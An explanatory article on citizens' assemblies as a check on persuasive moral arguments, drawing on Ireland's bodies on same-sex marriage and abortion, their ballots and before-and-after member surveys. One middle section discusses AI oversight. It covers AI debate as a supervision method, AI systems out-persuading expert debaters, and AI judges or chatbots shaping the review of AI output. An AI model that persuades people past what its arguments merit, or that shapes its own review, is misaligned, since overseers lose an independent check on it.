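# Citizens' assemblies as independent human review of contested moral questions

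## What a citizens' assembly is and why a moral argument might be put to one

A citizens' assembly is a body of randomly selected people, usually 50 to 200, who hear evidence on a public question over several days, discuss it and vote on recommendations. The Canadian province of British Columbia convened the first in 2004 to propose a new electoral system, out of concern that party loyalties might sway politicians who designed one. Ontario followed in 2006. Ireland later used two such bodies before its referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion, and France convened one on climate policy in 2019, after the Yellow Vest protests.

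Citizens' assemblies are one kind of "mini-public", the term political scientists use for randomly selected deliberating bodies of any size. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, keeps a database of mini-publics that holds 733 cases from 34 countries for the years 1979 to 2023, according to its *Innovative public participation*. The practice is still spreading. In Germany, organizers launched or completed 58 mini-publics in 2025, according to the *2025 review* (2026) of a report from the University of Wuppertal and the association Mehr Demokratie. Most mini-publics deal with the environment, town planning and other long-term policy. Only a small share deal with abortion, assisted dying and similar questions, so the evidence on how such bodies handle moral argument comes from rather few cases.

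### From the question to the report

Someone other than the members usually sets the question. In Ireland, both houses of parliament passed resolutions establishing the Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 (66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair) and the Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18 (99 citizens and a chair), and fixing their topics.

Many organizers now recruit members through a two-stage "civic lottery", which Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of a 2020 OECD report, traces to the Canadian firm MASS LBP. They first post invitations to a random sample of the population, typically 10,000 to 20,000 letters. They then draw members at random from the people who accept, adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. This second step, called stratified random selection, can correct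 for older people accepting more often, for example, but not for differences between those who accept and those who decline within the same demographic group. The remaining skew is called self-selection.

Before the first meeting, an advisory group, usually of academics, prepares briefing papers and proposes expert witnesses. Members spend the opening weekends hearing from experts, campaigners and people the issue affects, who present their cases in person and answer questions. Members can often ask for more information or additional witnesses, which is one reason for spreading the meetings over months.

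Discussion happens mostly at small tables, where a trained facilitator tries to give everyone a turn. German "planning cells", a cheaper kind of mini-public, have no facilitators, and Česnulaitytė notes that this leaves nothing to stop the more confident members from dominating.

Then the members vote. Somebody has to write the ballot paper, and this step deserves more attention than it usually gets. The Citizens' Assembly described the Convention's procedure to its own members in a note of March 2017. A support team of academics and lawyers drafted the ballot on Saturday night. On Sunday morning the members discussed the wording, put questions to experts and proposed changes. The chair settled the final text by asking the room for a yes or a no, with a show of hands if he heard objections. Members voted on paper, two academics and two members counted the votes in full view, and the chair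 announced the result before one o'clock. According to the note, there was little time for revisions, which limited how far the chair could respond to suggestions.

Members typically voted in steps. On the voting age, they voted first on whether to lower it at all (52 percent in favour), then on whether to lower it to 17 (39 percent) or 16 (48 percent), and then on side issues such as lowering it only for local elections, which 68 percent rejected. After the vote, the organizers write a report, often with a minority report for the views that lost, and the government responds.

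Two other kinds of mini-public appear often in the research. A citizens' jury, which the American Ned Crosby devised in 1971, follows the same stages on a smaller scale. In the OECD's data, an average jury has 34 members and meets for about four days, compared with 90 members and nearly 19 days for an assembly. A Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in 1988, is larger and much shorter, averaging 226 people and about a day and a half. Its participants make no recommendations but fill in the same survey before and after the event, and the result is the change in their answers. This makes the format useful for research on persuasion but less useful to a government that wants a verdict. Several British bodies that called themselves citizens' assemblies were closer to juries, and Česnulaitytė reclassified them, which left only six assemblies in the 2020 data.

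### Convincing arguments that a person may decline to accept

Citizens' assemblies exist to advise governments. The reason for thinking of them as a check on moral argument is separate and starts with one person and an argument.

Suppose someone gives you a six-step argument that it is wrong to have children. Each step seems plausible, and you cannot find a mistake. Must you accept the conclusion? Nobody thinks people unreasonable for rejecting Zeno's ancient proof that nothing moves, even if they cannot find its flaw, because they can see that things move. You cannot check a moral conclusion by looking. You have only a strong sense that the conclusion is wrong, set against an argument that seems right.

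The blogger Scott Alexander named the habit of siding with the strong sense in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), later reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex. As a young man he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history, and found it obviously correct, then read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct too. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and this went on for several rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories were about as well argued as Velikovsky's but contradicted one another. Most of them had to be false, yet each had seemed to him practically proven. He concluded that in ancient history his sense of being convinced was worthless, and that he should accept what the professors of archaeology believe.

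Suppose a well-made case in some field convinces a lay reader nine times in ten, whether or not it is sound. Being convinced then gives the reader no evidence about whether the case is sound, so he should keep believing whatever he believed before. Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most matters and applies this rule only in fields that he knows little about and where deceptive arguments are common. But he thinks most people should apply it far more widely, since almost any fluent talker could argue them into almost anything.

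The obvious drawback of the rule is that people who follow it reject true arguments along with false ones. They keep whatever they already believed, and Alexander points out that in some circles the belief that astrology does not work sounds weird. He admits that people who don't follow the rule are more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists, but also that only they can notice when a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong.

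Stubbornness in the face of a strong argument can lead people to the right moral answer or the wrong one. A law student commenting under Alexander's essay brought up *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization. Educated people of the time found the legal and scientific arguments for it excellent. Pierce Butler, the only justice to dissent, gave no reasons, and his stubbornness led him to the right vote. But in a port that lived off the slave trade, the same stubbornness would have made it just as easy to dismiss the first abolitionists.

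Medicine has found a partial way around the dilemma. Alexander describes someone who complained that doctors ignore exciting new studies, and then that between 50 and 90 percent of medical studies are wrong. Because so many studies are wrong, doctors refuse to be swayed by any single one and rely on specialized institutes to review all the evidence and report what holds up. Individual doctors can therefore be stubborn while the profession stays open to new evidence. Ethics has journals and professors but no institution whose verdict a puzzled layman could adopt in that way, and a citizens' assembly is one candidate for that role.

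### Arguments in bulk and no answer key

AI makes the need more pressing, partly because it can produce so many arguments. Writing an argument used to take some work, and that work was a weak sign that somebody competent thought the idea worth the trouble. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, relies on this in a post that the philosophy news site Daily Nous excerpted as *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026). He argues that readers have limited time, and that when a human expert writes a text, this is evidence that its view deserves some of that time. The same words from a language model would provide less of that evidence. In a comment on Daily Nous, Patrick Lin worried about opponents who use AI to produce arguments faster than any human could answer them.

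A good deal of such text already exists. In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, Noichl (2026) ran a sample of 11,954 published papers through a detector and found that the share of AI text rose after 2022 to around 12%. He acknowledges in the Daily Nous version, *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), that the figure depends on the choice of detector and threshold. In August 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude. The philosopher Simon Goldstein supplied the thesis, and he compared his part to that of a heavy-handed supervisor in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*. The journal banned AI-authored content within the month, as Daily Nous reported in *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.

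A ban of this kind turns learned helplessness into policy. It excludes arguments because of where they came from, so it would keep out even a sound and important moral argument if an AI system produced it. Dale Miller, another commenter on Schwitzgebel's post, wrote that publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's worth that it hardly matters whether a human wrote it. Good enough review would be an alternative to a ban because it would make the question of authorship much less urgent, but review that good is difficult to find.

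In other fields, people can test the product itself. A proof-checking program can verify a machine-written proof, and anyone can run machine-written code to see whether it works. Moral decisions have no answer key, as Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, and this undermines some of the best-known proposals for supervising AI. In one of them, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner. Researchers have shown that debate can help judges find the right answer in reading comprehension, mathematics and coding, but they could show this only because they already knew the right answers. Henselmans and colleagues add that leading AI systems now out-persuade prepared expert human debaters in live exchanges, so a bad justification may be hard to spot.

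Without an answer key, they test how well a system can defend its position. They gave nine AI models 200 hard moral dilemmas, identified the type of argument each model used, and asked the model the standard critical questions for that type. For an argument from analogy, one such question is whether the two cases are really alike. Judges then scored the answers for acceptable premises, relevance and sufficient grounds. The models did well, and the method caught self-contradictions and false premises. By design, though, it does not settle which position is right, since a defence based on consequences and one based on duties can both score highly while recommending opposite things. The method screens out broken arguments and leaves the reader to judge the rest, and the argument about having children was not visibly broken.

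### What a reviewing body would need

To be a useful check here, a reviewing body must tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, must not simply follow its organizers or witnesses, and must not depend on the source under review for its judgement. It can have any one of these qualities without the others, just as a coin toss is independent of every AI system and government but cannot judge arguments.

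Good arguments are hard to tell from persuasive ones, and Alexander's essay gives a reason for pessimism about whether an assembly could do it. If one lay person is easily persuaded, ninety may be no better. An assembly does give its members time, a chance to ask questions, and rival cases side by side, and reading rival cases is what finally stopped Alexander from being persuaded by Velikovsky. But he had already been through several rounds of expert rebuttal, and after each one he agreed with whoever had spoken last. Whether assembly members do better than he did is an empirical question. Assemblies also don't normally vote on arguments. The Convention voted on whether the constitution should allow same-sex marriage, and a member could vote yes while thinking that half the arguments for it were poor. Anyone who wants a verdict on an argument would have to put that question on the ballot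 or infer the answer from a vote on the conclusion.

Independence from organizers and witnesses matters because organizers can influence an assembly at many stages. They choose the advisory group, which chooses most of the witnesses, and their staff draft the ballot. If an assembly reliably ends up where its advisory group began, its verdict may still be sensible, but it is the advisory group's verdict, and asking the group directly would have cost far less. Some influence is legitimate. A member who changes her mind because a doctor corrected a factual mistake has used the process properly, but she is hard to distinguish from a member who also deferred to the doctor on the moral question.

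A newer worry is whether reviewers are independent of the source they review. Henselmans and colleagues used two AI models as judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were also among the nine models they were testing. The judges agreed on 89.6 percent of their pass-or-fail decisions, and people settled the rest. This agreement is reassuring only if the two models do not share blind spots. Expert human review has a similar problem. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, mentions AI-written referee reports alongside AI-written articles, so AI may now write both an article and its review.

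AI systems could still influence a citizens' assembly, although it seems better placed because its members meet in person. Practitioners and scholars already discuss using language models to summarize briefing papers, answer members' questions and draft statements that the whole group could accept, and any of these would let the system under review shape the review. Even without these uses, members of an assembly that meets over eleven months go home between weekends and can ask a chatbot about the question. If many of them consult the same one, their votes are no longer separate judgements.

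## Records of the Irish bodies on same-sex marriage and abortion

Ireland's Constitutional Convention and its 2016–18 Assembly finished their work before capable chatbots existed, so their members could draw only on witnesses, organizers, the news and one another. Readers can follow each question from the government's decision to refer it to the referendum because both bodies published their papers, programmes and votes.

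### The Convention's weekend on same-sex marriage

The Convention came out of the economic collapse of 2008–09. In 2011, angry voters put in a new coalition of the centre-right Fine Gael and the smaller, left-of-centre Labour Party, both of which had promised to involve citizens in political reform. Labour wanted a referendum on same-sex marriage, but the prime minister, Enda Kenny of Fine Gael, resisted one, according to *The Irish vote for marriage equality started at a constitutional convention*, a Good Authority article by David Farrell, Clodagh Harris and Jane Suiter, three academics who advised the Convention.

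The government put same-sex marriage on the Convention's list of eight topics, along with the voting age and the length of the president's term. A few days before the meeting, Eoin Carolan, a lawyer at University College Dublin, asked in *Ireland's Constitutional Convention Considers Same-Sex Marriage* (2013) whether a yes vote at the Convention would let the coalition's conservatives agree to a referendum without having to present it as their own idea. He also noted that recent polls suggested a substantial majority for same-sex marriage.

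The Irish constitution did not define marriage, but the courts had read the word to mean the union of a man and a woman. The constitution also gives special protection to the family founded on marriage, and can be changed only by referendum.

On Saturday 13 April 2013 the members heard first from lawyers, whose papers are in the official report of the Convention on the Constitution (2013). Gerard Durcan, a senior barrister, presented with two other barristers, Sarah Fennell and Eimear Browne. He explained the existing law and said members would have to consider whether a change should cover marriages made abroad as well as in Ireland, whether it should oblige the state to legislate or only allow it to, and who should count as a parent when a married same-sex couple brings up a child. The legal papers also compared the law in other countries and discussed several English custody cases, but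 they did not argue for or against same-sex marriage.

Jim Sheehan, a professor who described himself as a social worker and family therapist, spoke next about how children fare with gay and lesbian parents. He relied heavily on a review that Charlotte Patterson had written for the American Psychological Association. Patterson had found no study in which these children were at a significant disadvantage. Sheehan told the members that she was an author of 16 of the 150 studies in her own review. He also quoted Elizabeth Dunne, an Irish High Court judge who had heard evidence on the same question in 2006 and was not convinced that small studies, often of quite young children, could support a firm conclusion.

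Sheehan thought that the evidence pointed clearly in one direction but did not settle the matter, and that studies of gay fathers were scarce. He doubted that waiting for better research would help much, because even a long study of Irish children would compare families whose parents could marry with families whose parents could not. His careful testimony left the members to decide how much certainty they needed before changing the law.

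In the afternoon each side had half an hour. The Gay and Lesbian Equality Network, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the group Marriage Equality spoke for the change. Bishop Leo O'Reilly and Breda McDonald of the Irish Catholic Bishops' Conference spoke against it, as did the Evangelical Alliance and the Knights of St Columbanus. According to Good Authority, the speakers included adult children of same-sex couples, a gay opponent of the change and child psychologists, but the official programme lists Sheehan as the only expert on children. The day ended with a panel of five campaigners and commentators.

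Members discussed the question at their tables after the expert talks and again after the campaigners spoke. Supporters of change appealed to equality and personal freedom. They thought good parenting mattered more than the sex of the parents, and some hoped the change would reduce the bullying of young gay people. Opponents argued that marriage exists for having children and that children do best with a mother and a father. Some feared polygamy would follow, or that the state would force churches to perform the ceremonies. A third group was uncomfortable with full marriage rights but wanted better legal recognition for same-sex couples. They discussed a middle way with the expert advisers, but no consensus emerged in the time available and the Convention did not vote on it.

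The members voted on Sunday at 11:45 a.m., about 26 hours after Durcan began to speak. They decided to leave religious freedom off the ballot. The first question was "Should the Constitution be changed to allow for civil marriage for same sex couples?" The result was 79 for, 19 against and 1 with no opinion.

On the second question, the form of the change, 78 members voted for a "directive" amendment, under which the state "shall enact" laws providing for same-sex marriage, and 17 for a "permissive" one, under which it "may" do so. Some members feared that with permissive wording the state would delay the change or never make it. On the third question, members voted 81 to 12 that the state should also pass the necessary laws on parentage, guardianship and the upbringing of children.

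The official report prints these figures without a percent sign. Farrell and his colleagues read the first as 79 percent, while the constitutional law blog I-CONnect gives it as 79 members, a small difference in a body of 100. A bigger problem is that 33 of the members were politicians and the ballot was secret, so the citizens' votes cannot be counted separately. But if the figures are counts of members, at least 46 of the 66 randomly selected citizens must have voted yes, even if all 33 politicians did.

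The Convention published its report on 2 July 2013. The government then had four months to respond and to say whether and when it would hold a referendum, according to a minister's answer in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2013). It agreed to hold one in the first half of 2015 (MerrionStreet, *Referendum on same-sex marriage to take place in first half of 2015*). The Dáil, the lower house, debated the report on 17 December 2013 (Oireachtas, *Third Report of the Constitutional Convention*, 2013). On 22 May 2015, 62 percent of voters approved the same-sex marriage amendment, on a turnout of 61 percent (Saintraint, *Irish Constitutional Convention*, 2025).

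Farrell, Harris and Suiter think that this government would probably not have held the referendum without the Convention. They had worked for the Convention, so they were not neutral, but their claim is modest and about timing. By their count, the government had accepted only five of the Convention's 40 recommendations, so the Convention's approval was not enough to put a proposal on the ballot.

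### How abortion came before the 2016–18 Assembly

In 1983 voters approved the Eighth Amendment, which added Article 40.3.3 to the constitution to protect the right to life of the unborn "with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother". The amendment ruled out nearly all abortions, and a 2013 law allowed them only when there was a real and substantial risk to the woman's life, including from suicide.

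At the 2016 election Fine Gael proposed a citizens' assembly on abortion, while Sinn Féin, Labour, the Greens and the Social Democrats wanted outright repeal of the Eighth Amendment. The new government's programme promised an assembly "without participation by politicians", according to the Citizens' Assembly's website. Participedia's *Irish Citizens' Assembly*, an entry in an online collection of public participation cases, describes this exclusion as part of a trade-off that allowed abortion onto the agenda. Parliament approved the plan in July 2016.

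Carolan (2017), in *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*, reported that some people suspected a minority government with a lame-duck leader of using the Citizens' Assembly to put off a divisive referendum. Whatever its purpose, the referral did cause delay. It also led to a more liberal proposal than most politicians seem to have expected.

The government appointed a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy, as chair. Her advisory group consisted of specialists in constitutional law, medicine, medical ethics and political science. A polling company recruited the assembly's 99 members.

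### Five weekends of evidence

Laffoy described the programme to a parliamentary committee in September 2017 (Oireachtas, 2017). The Assembly first met on abortion on 26–27 November 2016, when it covered the history of the clause, the current law, and how doctors and the public crisis pregnancy service applied it. On 7–8 January and 4–5 February 2017, the members heard about topics they had asked for, including fatal foetal abnormalities, rape, abortion trends in other countries, and the experience of Irish women who travelled to Britain for abortions. Other speakers explained how laws are made and changed.

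On the fourth weekend, 4–5 March, members first heard how the clause affected medical care outside abortion, and a barrister explained what would happen if voters kept, deleted or amended it. They then heard recordings of six women whose crisis pregnancies had ended in different ways. On the Sunday, 17 campaigning and representative groups presented their cases and answered questions. Laffoy had planned to finish in four weekends, but in January she added a fifth, on 22–23 April, only for the ballots.

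The members heard 25 experts in medicine, law and ethics over about 80 hours of meetings. The public sent in about 13,000 submissions, and staff gave each member a random sample of 300 to read.

Laffoy said that she chose the experts for their ability to give impartial, factual information, except on ethics. For that topic she arranged an overview of moral reasoning, followed by pro-life and pro-choice speakers who discussed the moral status of the foetus and reproductive autonomy. Moral argument was a small part of the expert programme, which mostly covered law, medicine and the experience of other countries, but it came up again on the day set aside for campaigning groups. The Assembly spent most of its time on what the law was, how it affected people and what might replace it, so its records are limited evidence of how lay people judge moral arguments.

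### The ballots of April 2017

After inviting suggestions from members, Laffoy and her staff spent about 15 hours, by her estimate, working on the draft ballot papers with the advisory group. They sent the draft out before Easter. The voting took place in public, with booths, and a retired election official oversaw the count. The Citizens' Assembly (2017) published a transcript of both days.

The result of each ballot determined the next question. On the Citizens' Assembly's *Ballot 1*, members chose between saying that Article 40.3.3 "should be retained in full" and that it "should not be retained in full". A majority for keeping it in full would have ended the voting. Of the 95 remaining members, 91 were present, and they voted 79 to 12 (87 percent) against keeping it in full.

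In Ballot 2, members chose whether the clause should be "repealed, i.e. deleted and not replaced", or "replaced or amended". Campaigners had called for repeal for years, so many people expected that result. But Brian Murray, the barrister who had spoken in March, had advised that nobody could be certain what deletion would do. Parliament might become free to legislate, which he thought most likely. The courts might instead revive the position before 1983, when several judges had suggested that the constitution already protected the unborn, or they might find that women's rights to privacy and autonomy now prevailed. Laffoy went over these possibilities before the vote, and some members later complained that the advice had carried too much weight. Members voted 50 to 39 (56 percent) to replace or amend the clause, and two preferred not to give an opinion.

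In Ballot 3, the members voted on what kind of text should replace the clause. One option was a provision that "explicitly authorises the Oireachtas to legislate" on these matters, and the other was a provision that dealt with abortion directly in the constitution and so limited what parliament could do. The members changed the wording before they voted. Members at one table objected that the draft mentioned the rights of the unborn but not those of the mother, and the final text covered "any rights of the unborn and any rights of the pregnant woman". Another member wanted to delete the reference to the unborn because it seemed to bring back the clause they had just voted to remove. The reference stayed after Oran Doyle, a lawyer in the advisory group, replied that without it a court might find such rights elsewhere in the constitution and use them to limit parliament.

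The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* reports that members voted 51 to 38 for the option that gave the power to parliament. Carolan thinks members who wanted to replace the clause were clearly trying to make parliament's power certain, and he finds some logic in that because the law was unclear before 1983. Voting to replace the clause was therefore compatible with wanting much easier access to abortion, and the next day's results suggest that many members wanted it.

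On Sunday the members voted on the law they wanted parliament to pass. The draft had listed eight possible reasons for an abortion, but the Citizens' Assembly's *Ballot 4B* listed 13. For each reason members could choose "never", a limit of 12 weeks of pregnancy, a limit of 22 weeks, no time limit, or no opinion. The middle columns of the table give the share of members with an opinion who would allow abortion for that reason, and the limit that got the most votes. The last column gives the share of members with an opinion who voted for that limit or a later one.

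| Reason for the abortion | Would allow it (%) | Most popular limit | Would allow it up to that limit or later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life | 99 | None | 75 |
| Real and substantial risk to her life by suicide | 95 | None | 58 |
| Serious risk to her physical health | 93 | None | 52 |
| Serious risk to her mental health | 90 | None | 43 |
| Serious risk to her health | 91 | None | 47 |
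| Risk to her physical health | 79 | None | 33 |
| Risk to her mental health | 78 | 22 weeks | 63 |
| Risk to her health | 78 | 22 weeks | 66 |
| Pregnancy as a result of rape | 89 | 22 weeks | 61 |
| Foetal abnormality likely to cause death before or soon after birth | 89 | None | 61 |
| Significant foetal abnormality not likely to cause death | 80 | 22 weeks | 69 |
| Socio-economic reasons | 72 | 22 weeks | 43 |
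| No restriction as to reasons | 64 | 12 weeks | 64 |

The last row surprised people most. Of the 81 members with an opinion, 52 would allow abortion with "no restriction as to reasons" and 29 would never allow it on that basis. The phrase does not refer to time limits. Among the 52, 25 chose a limit of 12 weeks, 23 chose 22 weeks, and only four wanted no limit.

The recommended time limits for abortion had weaker support than the reasons for allowing it. Laffoy read out the votes for each limit, and when two limits tied on rape she used her casting vote for 22 weeks, so the most popular limit effectively became the recommendation. In four rows of the table, that limit lacks majority support. The clearest case is risk to physical health, where "no restriction as to gestational age" came first with 28 votes, although 56 members wanted either a limit or no abortion at all for that reason. On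 socio-economic reasons, most members would have allowed abortion at 12 weeks and most would have refused it at 22, but 22 weeks still received the most votes because members who opposed abortion for those reasons at any stage had no part in choosing the limit.

On a question added that day, the members voted 60 to 23 that the law should not distinguish between a woman's physical and mental health.

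### From the Assembly's report to the referendum

In *Closing Speech by Chairperson, Ms. Justice Mary Laffoy*, given at the end of the weekend, Laffoy (2017) told the members that their votes had given her a clear map for her report, and promised that it would record the dissenting votes too. She delivered the report to parliament on 29 June 2017. Parliament had set up a special committee of both houses on 4 April, before the Assembly voted. The committee began its public hearings in September, with Laffoy as its first witness. She reminded the politicians that the Assembly had only made recommendations and could not take over their role.

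The committee reported on 20 December 2017 and concluded that Article 40.3.3 should be removed. Its chair, Senator Catherine Noone, wrote that doctors did not feel the law supported them in giving women the care they needed, according to the Oireachtas' *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution publishes report* (2017). A press release listed on the Oireachtas' *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution* page is headed with the call for the clause to be "repealed simpliciter", meaning deleted with nothing in its place. The Assembly had rejected this option by 50 votes to 39, but the politicians on the committee chose it after hearing months of further evidence.

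In January 2018 the government announced that it would carry out the committee's recommendations. According to Participedia, however, the amendment it put to voters replaced the clause with a provision allowing parliament to legislate on abortion. This was close to what the Assembly had chosen on Ballot 3. On 25 May 2018 about 66 percent voted in favour. Parliament then passed a law allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks, as the Assembly had proposed. After 12 weeks the law is stricter than the Assembly recommended and does not allow abortion for socio-economic reasons or for non-fatal foetal abnormalities.

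### Why members voted as they did

Laffoy told the committee that the members had reached their results "not by chance or accident" but through a thorough and rational process. The records show which speakers the members heard, that members asked for more information and got it, and that some of their questions changed the ballot. This supports part of her claim, but it does not establish that the evidence produced the votes. Neither body's published record includes a vote taken before the first speaker, so a member who voted yes in April may have held that opinion from the start. This is a real possibility for same-sex marriage, since Carolan had pointed to polls showing a majority before the Convention met.

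The vote counts from the 2016–18 Assembly don't show whether the members who wanted to change the clause preferred to delete it or replace it, because the ballot was secret and members who wanted to keep the clause could vote on that question too. Twelve members voted on Ballot 1 to keep the clause. Only two people declined to give an opinion on Ballot 2, so at least ten of the twelve must have chosen between deletion and replacement. If all twelve chose replacement, the members who wanted change preferred deletion by 39 to 38, which matches the committee's later choice. If most of the twelve chose deletion, the members who wanted change clearly preferred replacement.

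A few members gave their reasons at the microphone, which most members did not use. One said they had voted for replacement because the legal advice suggested it would put parliament in a stronger position. Another said he had disliked the result of Ballot 1 but had stayed and voted on Ballot 2, and he was angry at the suggestion that the lawyers had misled anyone.

The Convention's report, by contrast, sets out many arguments on each side without names or numbers, so a reader cannot tell how many members found the equality argument persuasive, or whether Sheehan's evidence on children changed anyone's mind. To find that out, somebody had to ask the members before and after they heard the evidence.

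## Surveys of the Irish members before and after deliberation

David Farrell and Jane Suiter, who had advised the Convention, surveyed the members of both Irish bodies at the start and end of each weekend. Their figures show roughly how many members already favoured change when they arrived and how many came to favour it later.

### What the researchers could ask about abortion

At the 2016–18 Assembly, staff gave members a paper questionnaire every Saturday morning, collected it by the end of the first session, and handed out another towards the end of Sunday's meeting. *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020) uses the answers to track members' opinions on abortion over the five weekends.

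The chair, Mary Laffoy, and her secretariat had to agree to every question the researchers asked. They restricted the length of the forms and sometimes the wording, and did not let the researchers ask for members' views on abortion until the third weekend, in February 2017. By then members had spent two weekends hearing about the clause, the law and medical practice. The researchers also had no part in choosing the witnesses or planning the programme, and did not see how the organizers did so. Farrell and colleagues explain that people who run an assembly for a government must above all make it work, which can conflict with the needs of those evaluating it.

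The secretariat paid for part of the researchers' work, so they were not complete outsiders. Courant (2021), in *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms*, complains that a handful of scholars wrote most of the research on the Irish bodies while also helping to organize and promote them, and that they usually disclose this only in a footnote. The researchers' interpretation is therefore worth checking, and they published enough raw counts for readers to do so.

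### How far opinion on abortion moved

The members rated their agreement that "the current constitutional position on abortion should remain as it is" on a five-point scale. On the Saturday of the third weekend, 55 of 89 members (62 percent) disagreed, meaning they wanted some kind of change. Another 25 (28 percent) neither agreed nor disagreed, eight agreed, and one left the question blank. On the last Sunday, 75 of 87 members (86 percent) disagreed, four (5 percent) were undecided, and five agreed.

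Not everyone filled in both forms, so the researchers also compared the before and after answers of the 74 members who did. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks individual changes by size and checks whether the changes in one direction outweigh those in the other. The p-value was 0.026, meaning that if members had been equally likely to move either way, a result at least this lopsided would have turned up about once in 40 times.

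In a regression on 431 answers from 83 members, those who began in the middle of the scale shifted by roughly one point towards change. Members who already strongly wanted change did not move, as they were already at the end of the scale. The estimated movement was close to zero for members who strongly supported the existing position, but only six people held that view on the first Saturday, and only two more supported it mildly. Farrell and colleagues conclude that both the undecided and the opponents became more liberal. The sample is large enough to support this for the undecided, but it included hardly any opponents.

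Graduates changed their views less than other members, by about an eighth of a point on the scale (p = 0.042). This is weak evidence that less educated members' views were easier to change, because the gap was no longer significant when the researchers added age, sex and other traits to the model. The calculation also treated several answers from each member as if they came from different people, which overstates the strength of the evidence. Members who rated their own knowledge as low changed their views no more than the rest did.

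### Comparing the members with the public

Farrell and colleagues compared the members with 1,029 adults whom the company Ireland Thinks polled by telephone between 27 February and 3 March 2017. They report that 62 percent of the public favoured repealing the Eighth Amendment, which appears to exactly match the members' 62 percent on the first Saturday.

The two 62 percent figures have different bases. In the poll, 389 people were for repeal, 235 were against, 240 did not know and 165 would not say, so the 62 percent is 389 of the 624 who took a side. The members' 62 percent is 55 of all 89, including the undecided. Among the 63 members who took a side, 87 percent wanted change. If people who took no side are counted in both groups, the comparison is 62 percent of members with 38 percent of the public. On either basis, support was about 25 points higher among the members when they were first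 surveyed.

Some of this gap comes from the wording. The pollsters asked about removing "the right to life of an unborn child", while the members only had to say whether the current position should stay. A person who wanted to amend the clause without deleting it would count as a supporter of change among the members, but might well have answered no to the pollsters. The Assembly had many such members, and it later voted 50 to 39 to replace or amend the clause rather than delete it.

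Chance is unlikely to explain the rest of the difference. If the members had matched the public, about 24 of the 63 who took a side would have supported the existing position, but only eight did. A random sample of 63 people usually falls within about 12 percentage points of the true figure. Either conservatives had been less willing to join, or two weekends of evidence had already changed members' minds.

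### Who agreed to take part

RED C, the polling company that recruited the members, sent interviewers door to door. In each district they started at a random address, called at houses at set intervals and filled quotas for sex, age and social class. They told people which topics the Assembly would discuss. Farrell and colleagues found that media coverage of the Eighth Amendment rose in October 2016, during recruitment. They suggest that people who felt at odds with the prevailing mood were more reluctant to sign up, as in the "spiral of silence" that Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described in 1984. RED C also turned away anyone who had campaigned on one of the topics or intended to, and the researchers suspect that being asked about campaigning put off some non-campaigners.

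Members received no payment. The Citizens' Assembly's own note on recruitment says that this might produce a group more civic-minded than the population. Survey research in Ireland supports this concern. Walsh reports in *Can citizens' assemblies save our ailing democracies?* that people who are well educated, interested in politics or dissatisfied with the political status quo are more likely to take part. The last group matters most because the Assembly's first question was whether to change something.

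The quotas could not correct for any of this because nobody recorded what recruits thought about abortion. In its follow-up call, RED C asked recruits how the interviewer had found them, their occupation and age, whether they had campaigned and whether they could vote. Farrell and colleagues think future assemblies could also recruit by opinion, as two British ones have done. The Citizens' Assembly on Brexit asked possible members how they had voted in the 2016 referendum, and Climate Assembly UK asked about their attitudes to climate change.

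### What members thought before the first speaker

To estimate the members' views before February, the researchers relied instead on a broader question that the organizers allowed from the first weekend, which asked whether "the Constitution in its current form should be changed". In the national poll, people who agreed were much more likely to favour repeal. Among those who took a side on abortion, 89 percent of those who strongly agreed would vote for repeal, compared with 30 percent of those who strongly disagreed.

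On the first Saturday, 53 percent of the members agreed that the constitution should change, as did 52 percent of the public. Only 5 percent of members disagreed, compared with 22 percent of the public, and 41 percent were undecided, compared with 26 percent. The members filled in these forms around the first session, so the Assembly's witnesses can't have caused the shortage of opponents, which is good evidence of self-selection. By the third Saturday, agreement had risen only to 57 percent, which suggests that the first two weekends did not change members' views very much. Farrell and colleagues call their hypothesis of a built-in majority for abortion reform "partially confirmed", since so many members began undecided.

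However, the broader question about changing the constitution misses most of the difference between the members and the public on abortion. Among members of the public who were neutral on the broader question and took a side on abortion, 74 were for repeal and 57 against. When members gave the neutral answer, they usually wanted to change the abortion clause, with 63 of their answers rejecting the current position, five supporting it and nine undecided. The broader question therefore cannot show whether the difference on abortion existed in November or developed over the next two weekends.

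Turnover among members offered a way to test whether self-selection or the first two weekends mainly explained their support for change. According to the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members*, nine new members joined between the January and February weekends. They had attended none of the earlier meetings when they answered the first abortion question, though they could have followed them online. If they had been as keen on change as the other 80, self-selection would look like the main cause, and if they had resembled the public, the first two weekends would. The published article does not separate their answers from the others'. Nine people would have given only a rough answer, but a better one than the general question can give.

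Twenty-four replacements joined before or during the abortion weekends, 11 of them before the first. Farrell, Suiter and Harris (2018), in *'Systematizing' constitutional deliberation*, report that only 76 of nearly 100 members attended the first weekend and 81 the second. They say the earlier Canadian and Dutch assemblies kept their members far better, and think an important reason is that the Irish members were not paid. Laffoy stopped replacing people after February because newcomers would have had too much to catch up on. The members who voted in April had therefore not all heard the same evidence.

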